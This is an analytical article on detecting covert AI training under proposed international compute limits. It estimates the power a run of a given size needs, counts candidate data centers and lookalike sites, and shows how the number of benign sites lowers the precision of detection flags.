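# How many data centers could host covert AI training, and what that number does to detection

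## Why the number of ordinary data centers matters for finding hidden AI training

An AI developer trains a large model by running thousands of specialized chips together for months, usually in a data center, which is a building or group of buildings that houses computers with their power supply and cooling. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would forbid the largest training runs or allow them only under a license, because they fear that the most capable systems could help people build weapons of mass destruction or escape human control. A government or company that broke such an agreement would train in secret, so outsiders would have to rely on external signs, such as heavy electricity use, large cooling units beside a building, or a shipment of chips. Ordinary data centers show the same signs, so the more of them there are, the harder it is to tell from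 these signs which one, if any, holds a forbidden run.

Governments have so far stopped well short of such a limit. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither the dialogue nor the channel has any enforcement or verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The accord between the White House and six technology companies covers internal controls, board review and an external auditor, but none of the milestones in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* caps the size of a training run. Researchers have gone further on paper. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), examines how far the two countries could cooperate in checking each other's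 commitments.

### Checking a limit on training runs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes two violations that an agreement would need to detect: a training run that breaks the rules, for instance by exceeding the permitted size, and a data center that exceeds limits on computing capacity. Five of the paper's ten methods need little or no help from the suspected country. Analysts can look for cooling units and waste heat in satellite images, track electricity use, search customs records for chips, trace large payments, and encourage whistleblowers. Each method has a known way around it. For example, a violator could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, put the data center inside a power plant, or buy through shell companies.

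Wasil and colleagues want "early and reliable warning signs", where "reliable" means that a method would very likely detect a violation. This definition accounts for missed violations but not for false alarms. A method could catch every cheater and still be nearly useless if it also flagged every honest operator.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state acting alone can use satellite images and intelligence operations to learn the broad outline of another state's investment in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn what the computers are doing. They put more hope in cooperative checks on the chips themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also treats imagery as one method among several.

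One response is to track AI chips from the factory "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes. Few companies make the chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch. Developers, meanwhile, are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, each of which may look unremarkable. If inspectors could account for every chip, the number of data centers would hardly matter.

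Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect tracking to work well for new chips, so a search for hidden sites would be necessary only when an agreement begins, to find chips already sold. They also judge that this search is the part of verification most likely to fail. As the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, hidden sites get smaller and more like ordinary buildings, and the number of buildings to check grows. If the search fails, the agreement covers only the computing that its members choose to show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also devotes one group of its 28 candidate mechanisms to finding covert projects.

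*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research institute RAND, shows most precisely where the number of data centers matters. It splits verification into four subgoals. Inspectors must confirm that a party describes its declared uses of AI computing accurately (1.A), that those uses comply with the rules (1.B), that known AI data centers do no large undeclared work (2.A), and that nobody has hidden AI data centers or large scattered collections of chips (2.B). A cheater will pick whichever subgoal is easiest to get around, so even perfect monitoring of declared chips does little good if a hidden cluster would go unnoticed.

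The number of ordinary data centers matters for Subgoal 2.B. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements, because a careful state could defeat them. They would use them to list suspect sites for inspectors to visit, and the list gets longer as more innocent sites share the features that put a site on it. Whistleblower programs, interviews and chip tracking don't have this problem in the same way, and Baker and colleagues rightly rank them higher. But the technical methods still need years of development, and several of the others need the suspect's cooperation, while satellite images and public information are available now and without permission.

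Declarations shorten the list of candidate sites. If every lawful operator in a country declares its large sites, an undeclared AI data center is suspicious simply because it is missing from the register. This helps find a hidden site, meaning a facility whose existence or purpose nobody has declared, but it helps much less with a hidden workload, a forbidden run inside a known data center. Epoch AI, a research organization that maps large AI data centers from satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. It adds that companies may use one to experiment on, train or deploy models, so the view from outside may not show which of these is happening. The owner may not be the user either, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from hyperscalers, firms like Amazon,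 Microsoft or Google that run very large computing infrastructure for cloud or internet services. Some of these deals are secret, so even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, as Epoch AI concedes in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

### Measuring runs and sites

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and a compute threshold is the total above which a rule applies. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban runs above a specific threshold, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A frontier-scale training run is one near the largest of its time.

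An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of AI models efficiently. Data centers hold many kinds of AI chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100. A site with 10,000 H100e can do as many 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic common in AI) per second as 10,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains.

Chips are hard to count from outside a data center, but its power is easier to estimate. IT power is the electricity that a data center can supply to its computers, excluding cooling and other overhead, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten put a site with 10,000 H100e at roughly 10 MW, so we can roughly estimate from a site's IT power how many modern chips it could run. Convenient cut-offs for counting data centers are 10 MW, 100 MW and 1,000 MW.

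A candidate site is a facility with enough power, or enough power and AI chips, to host a training run above the chosen threshold, whether or not anyone suspects it of doing so. Nearly all candidate sites are presumably benign candidates, meaning they host no covert training.

### How often a warning is right

Suppose that analysts have a method that raises a flag, a warning from indirect signs that a site may be hosting covert training. Whether anyone should believe the flag depends on four quantities:

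- The base rate is the share of candidate sites that really host covert training.
- The sensitivity is the share of covert sites that the method flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign candidates that it flags.
- The precision is the share of flagged sites that really are covert.

People who design a method tend to report its sensitivity and false-positive rate. An official who has to decide what to do about a flagged site needs the precision, and that follows from the other three by Bayes' rule, which in counts is simply

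precision = true flags / (true flags + false flags).

True flags are the number of covert sites times the sensitivity. False flags are the number of benign candidates times the false-positive rate.

As an illustration with round numbers, a good detection method might have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If one covert site were hidden among 1,000 benign ones, the method would produce on average 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 true flags and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be 0.9 / 10.9, or about 8%.

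The chance that a flagged site is benign depends on how many benign sites there are, as well as on the detector's false-positive rate. Many people find this surprising because a false-positive rate of 1% sounds like 99% certainty, but it means only that the detector flags 1% of benign sites. The same confusion is common wherever the thing sought is rare. In an illustrative case in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay that AI-detection software flags has only about a 16% chance of being AI-written. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) makes the general point that a detector's score has no definite meaning without an assumption about how common the violation is.

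The example assumes that exactly one site is cheating, which is a guess in the case of covert training. If no site is cheating, the method still produces its ten flags, and all of them are false.

The flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a flagged site is covert more than eightyfold, from about 0.1% to about 8%. Analysts who could look closely at only a dozen sites would do well to start with the flagged ones, but they could not reasonably accuse anyone based on the flag alone.

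Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters (all figures are arithmetic on the example):

| Case | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 benign sites, sensitivity 90%, false-positive rate 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 1.0 | 10 | 9% |
| False-positive rate cut to 0.1% | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| Benign sites doubled to 2,000 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |

Catching every cheater barely improves precision, the share of flagged sites that are actually hiding AI training. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold improves it a great deal, but slightly more than half of flags are still wrong. Doubling the number of benign sites roughly halves precision, even though neither the detection method nor the cheater's behavior has changed.

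Requiring flags from two methods would reduce false alarms if the methods made independent errors. With that independence and the same error rates for both methods, a site that both flagged would be covert with a probability of about 89% (0.81 true flags against 0.1 false ones). Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining independent methods for a similar reason, though their aim is to miss fewer hidden sites. Outward signs are unlikely to provide this independence, because a large electricity supply, rows of cooling units and deliveries of AI chips all result from running a large AI data center, which is legal. An ordinary site flagged for one of these signs will often be flagged for the others, so the second flag adds little evidence, and much less than a report from an employee would.

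In the worst case, a method can detect large data centers but can't tell which are covert. It flags the covert site and all 1,000 benign ones, so its sensitivity and false-positive rate are both 100%, and its precision equals the base rate of 0.1%. Searching for a hidden workload by power use and cooling alone comes close to this worst case.

The harm from low precision depends on how a verifier responds to a flag. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous findings, in which a verifier could ask for clarification, investigate a particular facility, demand more intrusive access, call for a pause of the suspect's computing clusters, or impose partial penalties. An agreement could tolerate ten mistaken requests for clarification, but ten mistaken shutdowns would probably end it. Mistaken inspections would do less harm than shutdowns but more than requests for clarification,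 and inspections are likely to be scarce.

Earthquakes complicated nuclear arms control in the way that ordinary data centers complicate the search for hidden AI training. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and every on-site inspection was also an opportunity to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests. Daley stresses that both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

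Still, false flags limit how well such a bargain can work. Suppose the method above has produced ten false flags and inspectors choose at random among the flagged sites. Seven visits would then find the covert site a little less than 60% of the time, and three visits about a quarter of the time. These are calculated figures that allow for the one-in-ten chance that the method misses the covert site. With 2,000 benign sites and twenty false flags, seven visits would succeed only 30% of the time. An inspection quota that looked adequate when the parties signed could become inadequate within a few years merely because companies kept building data centers.

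So the worth of a flag turns on how many candidate sites there are, and on how fast that number is rising.

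## How large a site a frontier-scale training run needs

An agreement would set its limit in FLOP, but an outside observer sees buildings, whose size is easiest to describe in megawatts. To count candidate sites, analysts therefore have to estimate how many chips a run of a given size needs and how much power those chips draw. Both estimates rest on assumptions, and a reasonable change in any one can alter the answer by a factor of two.

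### From FLOP to megawatts

The number of chips that a training run needs is

chips = total FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × utilization × run time).

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a run achieves on average. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some hardware always fails during a months-long run.

The H100e is a convenient unit of chip speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases it on 8-bit arithmetic because, as far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3.958 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips many multiplications by zero. Most training runs don't use this shortcut, so Epoch AI halves the figure, making one H100e equal to 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second.

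A run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 90 days at 35% utilization needs about 18,600 H100e. Ninety days are about 7.78 million seconds, so one H100e performs 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10^6, or about 5.39 × 10^21 FLOP, over the run. Dividing 10^26 by 5.39 × 10^21 gives the number of H100e needed.

The second step uses another of Epoch AI's formulas:

IT power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14.

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip, which includes each chip's share of the server's CPUs, memory and networking. Multiplying by 1.14 to cover the rest of the IT equipment on the site gives about 1.45 kW per H100, or 27 MW for 18,600 of them.

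Newer chips need less power for the same work. A chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation draws about 1.2 kW, or about 2.1 kW after applying Epoch AI's combined factor of 1.74 for server and site overhead. It does roughly two and a half times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so it draws 0.83 kW per H100e, and the same run needs only 15 MW.

Today's large sites fall between these two values. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, a site in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, at 946 MW and 1.11 million H100e, or 0.85 kW per H100e. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e, or 1.27 kW per H100e. This is only a weak check on the conversion, since Epoch AI often infers a site's chip count from its power.

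To account for cooling and other overhead, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and by 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information about a site. A run of 10^26 FLOP should therefore need a facility with a capacity of 18 to 38 MW, measured at the grid connection.

Developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, so most figures are outside estimates. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest published estimate is now for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An article in the Italian magazine Internazionale, *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), puts it at almost 10^27 FLOP and more than fifty million times the figure for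 GPT-1, so the estimate lies between 9 × 10^26 and 10^27.

The table repeats the calculation for several sizes, assuming 90 days and 35% utilization throughout. The lower power figure is for Blackwell chips and the higher one is for H100s. All chip and power figures are calculated.

| Total FLOP | H100e needed | IT power needed | Real runs of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 186 | 0.15–0.27 MW | GPT-3.5 (2.6 × 10^24) |
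| 10^25 | 1,860 | 1.5–2.7 MW | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) |
| 10^26 | 18,600 | 15–27 MW | |
| 5 × 10^26 | 93,000 | 77–135 MW | Grok 4 |
| 10^27 | 186,000 | 150–270 MW | GPT-6 Astra (slightly less) |

Reports about Astra's hardware allow a rough test of the table's last row. Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president both say in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* that OpenAI used more than 100,000 Blackwell chips to train it. The run lasted 90 to 120 days at a single site in Abilene, Texas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). A hundred thousand of these chips equal about 250,000 H100e and need about 210 MW, over a third more than the table's 150 MW.

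One possible reason is that OpenAI's utilization was below 35%. If the run took 90 days and used 8-bit numbers throughout, utilization was only about 25%. Another is that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers for much of the work. Blackwell chips and H100s do 16-bit operations at about half the speed of 8-bit ones, so a 16-bit run needs about twice as many chips to do the same total FLOP in the same time.

Outsiders don't know which precision the leading developers use. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) counts in 16-bit to match GPT-4's training. Forum user Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, had assumed 8-bit training for some of Anthropic's Claude models but now leans towards 16-bit. It seems safest to treat the table as a lower bound that could be too low by a factor of two.

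Estimates that start from power capacity give similar results. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the same forum, starts with 300 MW, which would power about 200,000 H100s. Running them for three months at 40% utilization would give 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

These figures cover only the final run, not the experiments that come before it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, although its final run was smaller. A secret project would also need chips for experiments, unless it could copy a method that others had already worked out. It could run the experiments elsewhere, in smaller pieces, so they don't raise the minimum size of the site that hosts the final run.

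### What the proposed agreements would forbid

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed bans on training above a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets the strictest threshold, 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) sets it at 10^25, and both *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) set it at 10^27. The last two also limit computing speed, whatever the total.

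| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Site for such a run | Ban on speeds above | Site with that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 0.15–0.27 MW | none | |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 1.5–2.7 MW | none | |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 150–270 MW | 10^19 FLOP per second | 4–7 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 150–270 MW | 10^20 FLOP per second | 42–73 MW |

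The site sizes are also calculated, assuming the speed limits refer to 8-bit operations at a chip's theoretical peak. Depending on the proposal, the smallest site that could host a forbidden run ranges from a few server racks in an office basement to a large industrial plant. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, would have exceeded the strictest threshold. Every run in the first table falls below the loosest one, although Astra is only just under it.

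The speed limits do more than the totals to determine which sites matter. A site at the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would need about nine years at 35% utilization to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a cheater in a hurry would break the speed limit long before the limit on the total. The sites that matter under that proposal are therefore those above 4 to 7 MW, rather than the 150 MW that the total suggests. Under Aguirre's speed limit, the same run would take about eleven months, so the speed limit and the limit on the total are closer to each other.

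Besides banning the largest runs, three of the proposals require a license or monitoring for runs above a lower threshold. Miotti and Aguirre both set that threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set it at 10^22 FLOP and would also monitor any group of 16 H100s, which is two servers. They would ban post-training, the further training that refines an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP, an amount that 19 H100s could do in 90 days on less than 30 kW. Surveying buildings would not help find sites this small, so an agreement would have to rely on tracking chips and on informants.

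The case for a low threshold has grown stronger. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers begin at 10^25 FLOP, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* on IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. backslashN notes that the figure includes post-training and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on counting computation.

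Nesov's reply is more cautious. "Most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have taken more, and the relevant figure for an agreement is the computing needed for dangerous capabilities. He guesses that reproducing one of Anthropic's largest models with the best current methods would still take about 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, a site of 15 to 27 MW would be enough, or roughly twice that for training in 16-bit, but his guess involves several uncertain steps and uses no data from Anthropic about that model.

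### Cases that strain the definition

The table assumes a 90-day run, but a cheater could use a smaller site by training for longer. Over a full year, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 4,600 H100e and 4 to 7 MW. Lawful developers have also lengthened their runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer training times, but expects that trend to end, after which developers would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth. A model that takes a year to train may be out of date when it is finished, though this matters less to someone who wants one specific dangerous capability than to a company with competitors. A year-long run also gives neighbors, suppliers and staff more time to notice a covert site. A cut-off in megawatts therefore can't rule out a slow run on a site below it, but it can make such a run unattractive.

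A very large site could also complete a run quickly. At 35% utilization, the New Carlisle site could complete 10^26 FLOP in about two days if it did nothing else. Lee calculated in December 2025 that the largest data center at the time could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A forbidden run on such a site could use a small part of the chips for three months and barely change the total power draw. Astra, the largest run in the table, used about a quarter of the capacity that Epoch AI now lists for Abilene (250,000 of 1.02 million H100e). Large sites are therefore candidates for hidden workloads under every threshold in the proposals, and the smallest site that could host a run matters mainly in the search for hidden sites.

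Epoch AI sets no hard limit on how far apart buildings can be and still count as one site, but its rule of thumb is less than 10 km, whether or not a network connects them. This rule suits a count of places that inspectors would have to visit, because one operator can show them the whole campus. It is less suited to estimating how large a run the site could host, because a campus whose buildings have no fast link can train a model only as large as one building allows. At the biggest sites, one building already allows a large run. Epoch AI puts each building at Abilene at 147 MW of total power, or about 105 MW of IT power at its default ratio of 1.4 between the two. With Blackwell chips, one such building could do a run larger than Grok 4's in 90 days, so for the larger thresholds it makes little difference whether the buildings on such a campus are connected.

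Some sites have the power for a training run but not the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. The average is 75 MW, far more than a run of 10^26 FLOP needs, and single mines reach 500 MW. Mining machines can't train a model, though, so a mine could host a run only if its owner brought in AI chips. Under the definition of a candidate site, someone who can see only power has to count the mines, while someone who also knows where the chips are can leave them out. Including the mines gives a larger count but is safer, since their existing grid connections would make them convenient places to install smuggled chips.

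Other sites have the chips but use them to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Most of the world's AI computing power is not used for training or research by a leading developer. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the global supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Inference took about 44% of OpenAI's share, according to an estimate cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Arguably, a company would never take chips from paying customers for long. An Epoch AI researcher in the Transformer article calls it "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up half of its chips in a single run for three months.

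That argument holds for the very largest runs but not for smaller ones. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 2 to 3 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100e, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken less than 1% of OpenAI's share. An operator can switch some chips from serving users to training without changing the building, so a site that serves users has to count as a candidate. Since September 2026, Epoch AI has published estimates of how five leading developers divide their computing between research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). These figures cover whole companies, so they can't be used to rule out a particular site.

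Splitting one run across several sites causes the most trouble for a count that considers each site separately. Ten sites of 15 to 27 MW together have as many chips as one site of 150 to 270 MW, so a run of 10^27 FLOP could in principle take place without a large data center. The difficulty is that chips must regularly combine what each has learned from its share of the data, and links between distant sites are much slower than the cables inside one building. Low-bandwidth training methods reduce this traffic by exchanging updates less often or compressing them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these methods to spread runs over smaller facilities, and eventually over consumer hardware, which would make any given threshold harder to enforce.

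It is hard to tell how far developers have gone in splitting training runs across sites. OpenAI trained the largest run with a published estimate in one place, and Nvidia's chief executive expects a successor on 400,000 chips, which would about fill the Abilene campus, according to Infobae. Lawful developers who can build on this scale have limited reason to accept the drawbacks of splitting, though Epoch AI names training across more clusters as one way for runs to keep growing once they stop getting longer. A cheater has a much stronger reason to split a run, which is to stay below whatever size attracts attention, and might accept a run several times less efficient. But each additional site, with its own staff, power contract and chip deliveries, is one more place a search could find. If the previous section's example had ten covert sites instead of one, the same detector would raise nine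 true flags against ten false ones. The ten sites would be smaller, though, and would resemble a larger number of ordinary buildings, so the searcher would gain less than this.

### Why 10, 100 and 1,000 MW

The thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, so no single size cut-off works for all of them. Three cut-offs, each ten times the last, cover most of the site sizes that outsiders might be able to see.

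The lowest cut-off, 10 MW, is just below the 15 to 27 MW that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. A 10 MW site could still complete such a run more slowly, in about four and a half months with Blackwell chips or eight months with H100s, so the cut-off leaves some margin for slower runs. Satellite searches also become unreliable below about this size. Koopmanschap and Barten note that data centers above 10 MW usually have cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of their size, whereas the equipment at a 1 MW site resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. They acknowledge that their figure rests on one open study, and an intelligence agency might do better. For an agreement with a threshold of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, a count that starts at 10 MW can only give a lower limit, because it leaves out most of the buildings that could host a violation.

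A 100 MW site could complete about 4 × 10^26 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a range that includes the estimate for Grok 4. With Blackwell chips, it could complete a run of Astra's size in four to five months. This makes 100 MW the natural cut-off for frontier-scale training as of 2026. It is also the natural cut-off for the two proposals that allow everything up to 10^27 FLOP, if one ignores their speed limits. The cut-off is practical too, because Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many of the data centers below 100 MW.

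The highest cut-off is meant for the next generation of runs. Infobae estimates that 400,000 Blackwell chips would need about 1.2 GW, including a generous 50% allowance for cooling and other overhead. With Epoch AI's overhead, this is about 890 MW of IT power. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends held, the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100e, which would take about 2,100 MW of Blackwell chips. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100e.

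Of the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers, only New Carlisle has more than 1,000 MW of IT power so far, and Colossus 2 falls just short. News about "gigawatt" data centers can make such sites seem more common because it often gives the power of the whole facility, which is typically about 1.3 times the IT power. A data center advertised at 1 GW on that basis has about 770 MW for its computers, so it counts as a site above 100 MW but not above 1,000 MW.

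## Which ordinary sites a flag can mistake for a covert one

A size cut-off sets how large a site an analyst should look for, but which ordinary sites to count depends on the sign the analyst uses. Electricity records turn up aluminum smelters as well as data centers, satellite images turn up warehouses, and customs records turn up lawful buyers of AI chips. There is therefore no single number of ordinary sites against which to judge a flag. A false-positive rate of 1% produces a few false flags when applied to a few hundred data centers, but far more when applied to every large building in a country.

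### Hidden sites and hidden workloads

The population also depends on whether the analyst is searching for a hidden site or a hidden workload. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate subgoals, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) likewise treats AI chips at undeclared locations as a separate problem. It proposes challenge inspections, which one party can demand to settle a suspicion about a particular place. Every benign site that resembles a hidden one could use up one of these inspections.

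Analysts searching for a hidden site can rule out data centers they already know about. If operators in the earlier example had declared 950 of the 1,000 benign sites, only the other 50 could be falsely flagged. The method would produce 0.5 false flags instead of ten, against the same 0.9 true flags, and its precision would rise from 8% to about 64%. In a search for a hidden workload, analysts can't rule out any declared site, because the covert run is at one of them, so precision stays at 8%.

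A register would probably help less than this in practice, because some lawful data centers would stay off it. Scher and Thiergart point out that some hold a government's classified networks, which makes inspecting them politically difficult, and a state might be just as reluctant to list them. The register would also omit other sites that draw a lot of power, so analysts using power draw could still flag a smelter by mistake after ruling out every data center in the country.

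Searches for hidden workloads can wrongly flag a different kind of ordinary site. Scher and Thiergart describe power accounting, in which a verifier compares the electricity a site's declared chips should use with what the site draws. An excess suggests undeclared chips. They warn that the comparison is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary processors. A cloud campus with several generations of hardware would therefore be easier to flag by mistake than a new site full of identical chips, even if the new site is much larger.

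### Five populations, one inside another

The benign populations fit roughly inside one another, from the widest to the narrowest:

- large steady electricity users of any kind
- data centers above the size cut-off
- data centers above the cut-off that contain AI chips
- data centers with enough AI chips in one place for a run above the threshold
- data centers with enough AI chips that nobody has declared

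An analyst needs a new kind of information each time they narrow the list of possible sites. Electricity records alone can narrow it only to large, steady power users. Images of buildings can then rule out most factories, which leaves data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Ruling out those without AI chips takes some knowledge of the hardware inside.

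That last step matters because most data centers have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI. AI's share has presumably grown since, and a share of electricity isn't a share of sites, but the figure gives a sense of how many benign sites a method includes if it can't detect the chips.

The lookalikes also change with the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten trace how the signs weaken as a site shrinks from 10 MW to a hundredth of that:

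| IT power | Other users with a similar steady load | Typical cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges | Air-cooled chillers |
| 0.1 MW | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock operations | Packaged air conditioners |

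### Steady power draw

A large data center draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less when they are empty. Among the ordinary sites that could be mistaken for a covert 10 MW data center, Koopmanschap and Barten give a count only for cryptocurrency mines, citing the 137 American mines that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) had identified by early 2024. According to EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), the usual total of 10,275 MW for the mines' maximum demand covers only the 101 mines for which the agency could establish it, an average of about 102 MW each.

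EIA's count of 137 mines is probably too low. EIA compiled it from trade publications, company reports, news articles, web searches and miners' replies to members of Congress, so it would have missed mines that attracted no attention. The agency planned a mandatory survey but withdrew it in March 2024 during legal proceedings with Bitcoin mining companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) still uses the figure of 137 and reports that EIA had not tried again to run one by April 2026.

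Newer figures exist only for electricity. The US Department of Energy estimated that American cryptocurrency mines used between 25 and 100 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average draw of about 3 to 11 GW. A 2025 draft report by New York State covers 11 operators that together use about 7.7 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 80 MW each. In Texas, companies had requested 226 GW of large grid connections by December 2025, of which cryptocurrency mines accounted for about 20 GW and data centers for 73%. Many such requests never lead to construction.

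There may be about 180 to 360 Bitcoin mines worldwide, by a crude estimate that assumes mines elsewhere are as large as American ones. The estimate divides the 137 American mines by the US share of mining, which was about 38% in January 2022 and about 75% of the power that miners reported in a 2024 survey covering roughly half of the network. Not all of these mines exceed 10 MW, but there are enough of them to matter beside 335 to 1,325 data centers.

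Hourly electricity records, unlike annual totals, could distinguish some cryptocurrency mines from data centers. Miners often cut their consumption when power is expensive, and some grid operators pay them to do so. An AI developer in the middle of a training run has much less reason to leave costly chips idle for an afternoon.

Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants may cause fewer false flags than their size suggests. They are conspicuous and mostly long established, so analysts could identify each one once and exclude it from later lists. They would still need to recheck these exclusions regularly, because sites are sold and put to new uses. EIA notes that two cryptocurrency mines in Rockdale, Texas, each of which can require up to 500 MW, stand on the site of a former aluminum smelter.

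Lookalikes are far more numerous at smaller sizes, but nobody has a good count. For steady loads of 100 kW, Koopmanschap and Barten write that the United States has millions of mid-size customers with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock operations. That is probably too high. EIA's 2018 building survey, which they cite, found 5.9 million commercial buildings. About 2.9 million had between 5,000 and 100,000 square feet, and many of those must be offices, shops and churches that close at night. Still, even a small fraction of 2.9 million would far exceed the number of data centers.

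### Heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a 10 MW site must remove about 10 MW of heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for this reason. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking at how a building's temperature changes rather than how hot it is, since a data center's temperature may stay within a narrow range all day while its chips run and its cooling keeps up.

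Checking whether a site stays warm around the clock would help rule out offices and schools, which cool down when people leave, but not hospitals or factories that run continuously. More ordinary sites may resemble a covert data center in their heat than in their electricity use, because a paper mill or chemical plant that burns fuel on site gives off heat that its electricity use doesn't account for.

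### Building shape and cooling equipment

The cooling equipment of a 10 MW site looks out of place because the building can be so small. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100e would fit in about 2,000 square meters, or 21,500 square feet. Cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, are economical for a data center only above 5 to 10 MW. EIA's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024) reports from the 2018 survey that about 43% of US commercial buildings larger than 200,000 square feet had one, against about 3% of smaller buildings. EIA left cooling towers out of the building-by-building data it publishes because a feature visible from outside could identify a particular building.

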